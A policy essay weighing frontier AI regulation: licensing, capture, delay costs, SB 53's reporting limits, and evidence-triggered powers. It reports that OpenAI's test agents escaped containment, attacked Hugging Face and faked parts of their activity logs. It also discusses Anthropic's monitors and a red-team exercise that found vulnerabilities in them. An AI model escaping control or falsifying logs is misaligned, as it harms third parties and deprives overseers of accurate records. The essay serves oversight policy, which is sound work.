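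Secrecy also makes abuse easy. The Center imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" while denying it to the Democratic counterpart. It also imagines the administration holding back one company's model while a rival company in which the president's family has invested sells its own. The Center gives no evidence that either has happened. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so the company had reason to wonder whether the export controls were only about security.

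The Center for American Progress objects to how the administration used its power against Mythos, but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, including public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote to override the president. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restrictions on release more generally, but by their own criteria an improvised control with no appeal is more "extraordinary" than a licensing law would be. If governments are going to stop releases in an emergency anyway, it is safer to pass a law beforehand.

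A statute would not remove the danger completely. An office that answers to the governor would control SB 27's limits, and the governor could use them to favour a donor or punish a critic. The required findings would help because a court could compare them with the evidence. It would help more if someone outside the governor's control, such as an independent panel, had to confirm any limit within a few weeks.

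### Capture by large companies

"Regulatory capture" covers two worries. Large companies may welcome rules that keep out competitors, and regulators may come to share the industry's views. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge both and suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply, independent expertise for regulators, and waiting periods before officials take jobs in the industry.

How far a rule protects large companies depends on the type of rule. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests and paperwork. That is 0.1% of the revenue of a laboratory that earns $20 billion a year, and twice the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. The cost would matter less to the start-up if it was already spending $300 million to train a frontier model, but its burden would still be heavier than its rival's. A limit on AI research has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders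 while others catch up. Mowshowitz makes this point about AB 1 and SB 27, which he says would actively disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more personal objection to Amodei's plan. Karpf agrees that competition is driving companies towards recklessness, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Investors did not seem to mind the first steps either. According to Parekh, the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Karpf's suspicion is a reason to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, but it has little bearing on whether a speed limit is a good idea, particularly one several times stricter than the company's own.

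### Regulators who know less than the companies

The objection about knowledge is harder to answer. Anthropic used to worry that detailed rules would produce useless paperwork and miss the real dangers, but it now says the risks are clear enough. That is true of cyberattacks, but an agency would still have no agreed way to measure loss of control.

Even a good test would make many mistakes if dangerous models were rare. Suppose two of every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and the agency's test catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models tested, it would fail about 11, nearly ten of them safe. It would also pass a dangerous model about once in every 250 applications.

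These numbers are a strong argument against treating a failed test as a ban, but a weaker one against requiring approval, because an agency could respond to a failure by asking for further tests or better safeguards. A false alarm would then delay a company by some weeks, which is tolerable if the alternative is a small chance of catastrophe. But the agency needs staff who can tell a false alarm from a real one. Anderljung and colleagues consider expert staff crucial to effective regulation, since regulators without them depend on the companies for information and enforce little. Disclosure laws have an advantage here, because the government can start collecting information under them while it is still hiring.

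### Open models and foreign developers

A government can't switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An agency's last chance to control an open-weight model is therefore before its release, so it should want better evidence before approving one. Anderljung and colleagues call open releases an important public good, but compare the most capable models to newly discovered software flaws, which researchers keep quiet until the affected company has had time to fix them. The comparison is helpful because it implies that most restrictions on open models should be temporary.

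Foreign developers are a larger gap. The EU can bar a Chinese company from selling its model in Europe, but the model's files would remain on the internet. If American companies had to hold a model back for a year and a Chinese laboratory published an equivalent after six months, the last six months of the delay would protect nobody from misuse. Amodei proposes slowing China down by restricting its access to advanced chips, while seeking an agreement on safety. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Their argument supports only delays shorter than the American lead.

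Restrictions on misuse lose most of their value once an equivalent model is available elsewhere, but rules to prevent loss of control, which govern how a developer contains its own agents, remain useful. For example, a rule that stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping would have protected Hugging Face whatever Chinese companies were doing at the time.

### What delay costs

If AI speeds up medicine, delaying a model's release can lead to deaths. In his September essay, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. The harm from delay varies greatly with the design of the rule. GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in its limited preview. Anthropic, which wants drug approval to speed up, says a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline. An AI model delayed that long would be obsolete by the time it was released.

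A speed limit on research delays a company's research by less than the full length of the wait. Customers can use the new model immediately, and the company's researchers continue to work with the old one, so the company loses only the extra speed the new model would have given them. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the work done in 90 days with the old model would have taken 45 days with the new one, so a 90-day wait delays the research by 45 days.

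| Effect of the new model on research speed | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule therefore holds companies back only slightly while AI contributes little to research, and much more as AI takes over, which is also when mistakes would be hardest to catch. Few regulations adjust automatically like this. A cap on computing power, for example, would hold companies back by a similar amount whether or not their models were good at research.

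A waiting period achieves little unless somebody examines the new model during it. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic producing one estimate of how quickly the company was improving its models. Anthropic's 14-day period would have been too short for that work, as would a 60-day one. Of the available options, only the 90-day period would let an outside team finish before the model began to help build its successor.

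## Whether transparency can address catastrophic risks

Officials who have the power to stop a model can use it only once they know of a danger, so a frontier regime needs information as much as a transparency law does. Transparency laws provide some of that information but not the power to stop a model. Whether that is enough depends on what happens between the first sign of danger and the harm.

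### Five conditions

Disclosure can prevent a catastrophe only if all of these hold:

1. The developer notices the danger.
2. The developer has a duty to report it.
3. The recipient understands the report.
4. Someone has the authority to act.
5. There is still time to act.

A transparency law requires developers to report, and it can make reports more useful to the recipient by specifying what they must contain. It does little to make developers look for danger, and it doesn't give officials the authority to stop a model. This lack of authority matters less if the developer acts on its own, since a company can switch off its own model. Preparing a report may also lead a company to find problems it would have missed, as seems to have happened with water suppliers. Transparency alone fails when the developer doesn't look for danger, or finds it and carries on.

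| Scenario | What fails under transparency alone | What ordinary law and resilience add | What only a power to stop could add | Where that power would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user seeks help with a biological weapon | Duty to report, if nobody has been hurt | Criminal law; screening of DNA orders | Keeping a model off the market until its safeguards work | Models that anyone can download |
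| Thieves copy a model | Duty to report, and time | Criminal investigation; stronger defences at likely targets | Barring a poorly protected company from training the model | The stolen copy |
| Agents escape control inside a company | Noticing, then the duty to report | Lawsuits; defences at the target | Suspending the work after early warning signs | Signs that nobody noticed |
| AI automates AI research | Understanding and authority | Very little directly | Slowing the research | Foreign developers; disputed measurements |

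### A user who wants a biological weapon

Suppose a customer spends several weeks asking a model how to make a virus more dangerous, and the company's monitors flag the conversations. SB 53 doesn't require the company to tell anyone, because the requests have hurt nobody and the model has not deceived its developer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies don't have to tell the Office of Emergency Services even about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, although the law protects employees who report one.

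The other conditions are easier to meet. Developing a biological weapon is a crime, so the police have the authority to act if the company calls them. They may also have time, because the customer would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. A duty to report credible attempts would fill much of this gap without a licensing system. It would not help against an attacker who used a downloaded model, though DNA screening still might.

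A regulator with the power to stop releases could keep a model off the market until its safeguards worked. Because this restricts the model instead of individual users, it would also obstruct attackers whom no monitor would have flagged. But the protection lasts only until someone publishes an equivalent model.

The American government has faced a similar choice before. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall a 1995 bill that, as first written, would have criminalised posting any bomb-making instructions online. Congress later passed a narrower version aimed at people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. This is a precedent for punishing intent rather than restricting information, though a model can help an attacker more than a manual can because it answers follow-up questions and corrects mistakes.

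### A stolen model

Thieves could copy two terabytes of model weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. Even a report within 24 hours would come too late to prevent the theft, and SB 53 requires no report unless someone is killed or injured. As Brookings notes, the law requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but a description detailed enough to assess those protections would also help thieves.

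Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that developers should have to report the theft of a model even if it has caused no harm. A prompt warning could give banks and power companies time to repair weaknesses that someone might use the stolen model to find, even though reporting can't bring the model back.

Ordering a developer to shut down a model after it has been stolen could make matters worse. The order would turn off the developer's copy, which defenders might be using to find weaknesses the thief could exploit, while the thief's copy kept running. Government power is more useful before training begins, when an inspector could bar a company from building a highly capable model on poorly protected computers. Even then, a determined foreign intelligence service might still break in or bribe an employee.

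### Loss of control inside a company

In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reports. According to Reuters reporting summarised by Saunders in *AIPolitics 25*, at least a week passed between the model's first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realisation that it was responsible. The evidence was in OpenAI's own logs. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI called.

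OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. It acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, which would have made them harder to catch.

A duty to report would have added little to what the public learned in July. If California had required a report and OpenAI had discovered its role on July 20, the report would have been due on August 4, nineteen days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

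The report might also have been hard to interpret, because California requires little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would need to know, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long the breach went undetected, whether similar incidents had happened before, and how the company planned to restart testing safely. Without those details, an official couldn't tell an unlucky accident from a reckless testing programme. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited even the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

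The attack is good evidence for resilience, because Hugging Face's own defences ended it without help from any regulator. But Hugging Face is a software company, and a rural hospital might have taken much longer to notice the same intruder.

The power to stop testing would have been most useful in May, when an official who knew about the irregular activity could have suspended the tests until OpenAI explained it, perhaps weeks before the attack. But the official would first have had to recognise that the activity mattered, and large developers now produce an enormous number of possible warning signs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. Real-time monitors blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for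 further checks and sends the 50 or so most serious to a person.

Those figures are a reason to put skilled inspectors inside companies, since nobody could send every blocked action to a government office. But the figures don't show how much the monitors miss. Charnock and colleagues describe a three-week exercise in which David Rein of METR attacked part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A shutdown power is no use against an escape that gets past the monitors unless someone outside the company notices it, as Hugging Face did.

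### AI that automates AI research

Automated AI research is a different regulatory problem because the danger can grow without an accident, a victim or a broken promise. A company can have AI do more of its research, get better models sooner and use them for still more research. Each step may be legal and profitable. Anthropic, quoted by The Decoder, says rare cases of misalignment could compound under full recursive self-improvement, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

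Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. The company estimates that Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Led" means roughly that Claude could complete most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work completely on its own. The estimates rely partly on Claude's own judgment, because the company used the model to study how staff performed each kind of task and a separate copy to assign the ratings. A constant bias in those ratings would affect both months, so it would not easily explain such a large rise.

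METR instead measured the results of the research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On an index that combines benchmark scores, METR estimated that the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

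Even a doubling implies a much larger change in how quickly people work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and the computing power stays the same, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.
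3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the pace may take a speed-up of about ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment, calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. The second step depends heavily on the assumption that work and computing power matter equally. If computing power mattered more, researchers would need a larger speed-up to produce the same progress.

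A developer can notice this danger, since Anthropic is already measuring it. Developers could in principle report it in the confidential summaries SB 53 requires. Understanding it is harder, because experts with access to the same company disagree about how fast it is moving. Even an official who understood the report would have no authority to slow the research.

Ordinary law adds little, because a court can't compensate people for an acceleration in AI research that hasn't yet hurt them. Resilience measures can prepare society for the resulting models, but the time available to prepare keeps shrinking. Only a power to limit the research, through a waiting period or a cap on computing, would address the cause. That power would fail against developers abroad, or if officials couldn't agree on how fast the research was moving.

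### Reports every 15 or 90 days

The table compares the reporting intervals with three measures of how quickly AI changed in 2026. The task-length figure comes from METR's tracking, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June.

| Measure | Change in 15 days | Change in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete alone, doubling every four months | 9% longer | 68% longer |
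| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, at the average rate from February to August | 2 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| Anthropic's progress on the benchmark index, at 1.9 times the old rate | Equal to 28 days before | Equal to 171 days before |

A 15-day delay is tolerable for trends like these, but SB 53's 15-day deadline applies to incidents, which can be over in hours. Summaries of internal use come only every three months.

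Averages also hide how abruptly a trend can appear. Claude's share grew at least 26-fold in about six months, or doubled every five and a half weeks on average. At that pace, if one quarterly report showed 5%, the next would show about 25%. The first figure would seem unimportant to the regulator, and the second would require immediate action. Growth must eventually slow because the share can't exceed 100%, but it might not slow until people have lost most of their chance to respond.

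If Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, researchers could do as much work during a 15-day reporting period as they once did in 150 days. They would make less than 150 days' progress, since experiments still need computing power, but an official who took two weeks to read the report would be responding to an out-of-date account of the company.

A plan to disclose first and legislate later can fail even if every report arrives on time, because legislation takes far longer than any report. California's legislature introduced AB 1 in December 2026, five months after the Hugging Face incident. If the bill followed SB 53's timetable, the governor would sign it in September 2027 and it would take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the incident. If task lengths kept doubling every four months, they would have grown more than twentyfold by then. Lost Coast Outpost reports that Newsom planned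 an executive order to begin some administrative work before the bills passed, which might save a few months.

### Two readings of 2026

Supporters of transparency can argue that 2026 went roughly as they had promised. Disclosures documented dangers that had been hypothetical, and lawmakers responded. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says it should not be the last. Because the law contained a specific threshold, legislators could ask at a hearing on August 10 why the OpenAI attack had fallen below it. They opened their next session with 21 AI bills. Newsom's administration recommended baseline safety standards and emergency shutdowns. Both resemble parts of SB 1047, though the governor still says that vetoing it was right at the time.

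SB 53 deserves only some of the credit. Hugging Face announced the attack because it was the victim, OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, and METR investigated by invitation. The attorney general obtained more information under general law. Companies may also have given California useful information in their confidential summaries, but outsiders can't check. The year's events are therefore good evidence that disclosure can change policy, but much weaker evidence that SB 53 produced the disclosures.

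Critics say SB 53 neither prevented the year's main incident nor captured it through its reporting rules. The complaint about prevention is a little unfair, since the law promised evidence rather than secure test environments. The complaint about reporting is much more serious because collecting information about dangerous incidents was one of the law's main purposes. Arnold and Llerena identify the design mistake. Before the reporting duty applies, someone has to decide whether an incident involved deception and revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but officials need the report to judge that. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

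Some critics think California should have enacted SB 1047 in 2024. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he was running for Congress and had an obvious reason to defend the vetoed bill. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Its audits might well have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. Its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models would have helped less, because OpenAI didn't know that it needed to shut anything down.

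The critics are right that SB 53 is too narrow, but a broader definition of an incident would have covered the attack without giving the state power to stop a model. A better argument for that power, from the same year, is that OpenAI kept running its tests after detecting irregular activity, and no official could have made it pause even with a complete report.

### Stronger powers triggered by evidence

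A legislature could require disclosure now and include stronger powers in the same law, to take effect when specified evidence appears. This would avoid an 18-month wait for new legislation after a warning. It would also partly address the concern about regulating on speculation, because the powers would not be used unless the evidence appeared.

Anthropic's safety framework already contains a trigger of this kind. Cotra explains that the company reaches its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" if its models are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup.

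The definition is unusually precise, but people still disagree about whether Anthropic has met it. In November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of two, so the effect of a law would depend on who had the burden of proof. A regulator that had to prove progress had doubled could not yet act, but a developer that had to prove it had not doubled would have to stop.

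A law could rely less on a single number by adding steps. An estimate of 1.5 might require an outside assessment, while an estimate of two might start a waiting period for new models, which the developer could end early by showing that it could supervise them. A mistaken estimate would then cause an unnecessary assessment before it caused an unnecessary pause. This would be less disruptive than treating every warning as an emergency, and it would still let regulators act before they were certain.

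The trigger could instead be based on something easier to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and it falls as the model improves. A company would cross each limit only after reaching a certain milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

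Pachocki's proposal sensibly connects more capable models to better supervision. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could make a model much more capable at that stage without changing that loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is willing to work on shared measures but says a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss. The proposal is also voluntary, so a company under commercial pressure could change its limits.

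### Who would decide

A developer has the best information about the risks of its own systems, but also the worst conflict of interest in reporting them. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic was preparing for what could be the biggest initial public offering ever when METR published its assessment. Announcing that it had crossed a danger threshold could have raised or lowered the offering price. The company's analysis is also worth checking. In May, a METR review concluded that Anthropic's case for its February assessment of risks from automated research was inadequate, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

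An outside evaluator can correct such mistakes, but shouldn't make the final decision. Voters can't remove METR's staff, and the public can't see most of the evidence METR found informative. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation for reporting a danger or helping a government investigation.

The legislature should define the kinds of evidence that count and the consequences of each, since these are decisions about how much risk the public will accept. It should leave the choice of tests to an agency, which can update them faster. Arnold and Llerena support narrow rulemaking authority of this kind for incident reports and reports on unreleased models. Independent evaluators could then measure whether a developer had reached a trigger, and a named official could decide whether to use the resulting power. An order should expire automatically if independent reviewers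 don't confirm it in time.

It is less clear which government that official should work for. Arnold and Llerena think the federal government will often have to lead on national security and loss of control, because states may lack the expertise, resources and political legitimacy. But some state laws limit the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments, so California could have the evidence that justified an intervention while a federal official had the power to intervene. A staged law would need to let state and federal officials share confidential information before an emergency.

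Export controls, which the Lawfare editor Alan Rozenshtein has called a de facto kill switch, gave the US government the power to stop AI releases in 2026 without a defined trigger. Anthropic's framework defines a trigger, but its weakness is that the company decides when it applies.

Some regulatory powers have to apply before any trigger. The first clear evidence that a company's security is inadequate may be the theft of its model, so security standards have to apply before the company trains the model. A test before release can trigger restrictions on a model that helps people make biological weapons, but only if the law requires someone to run the test. A model's attempts to escape can trigger a pause in internal use if the developer monitors its agents well enough to detect those attempts. Automated research suits a staged approach best because it leaves measurable evidence as it grows,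 but the thresholds would have to be low enough for officials to act while people still direct most of the work.
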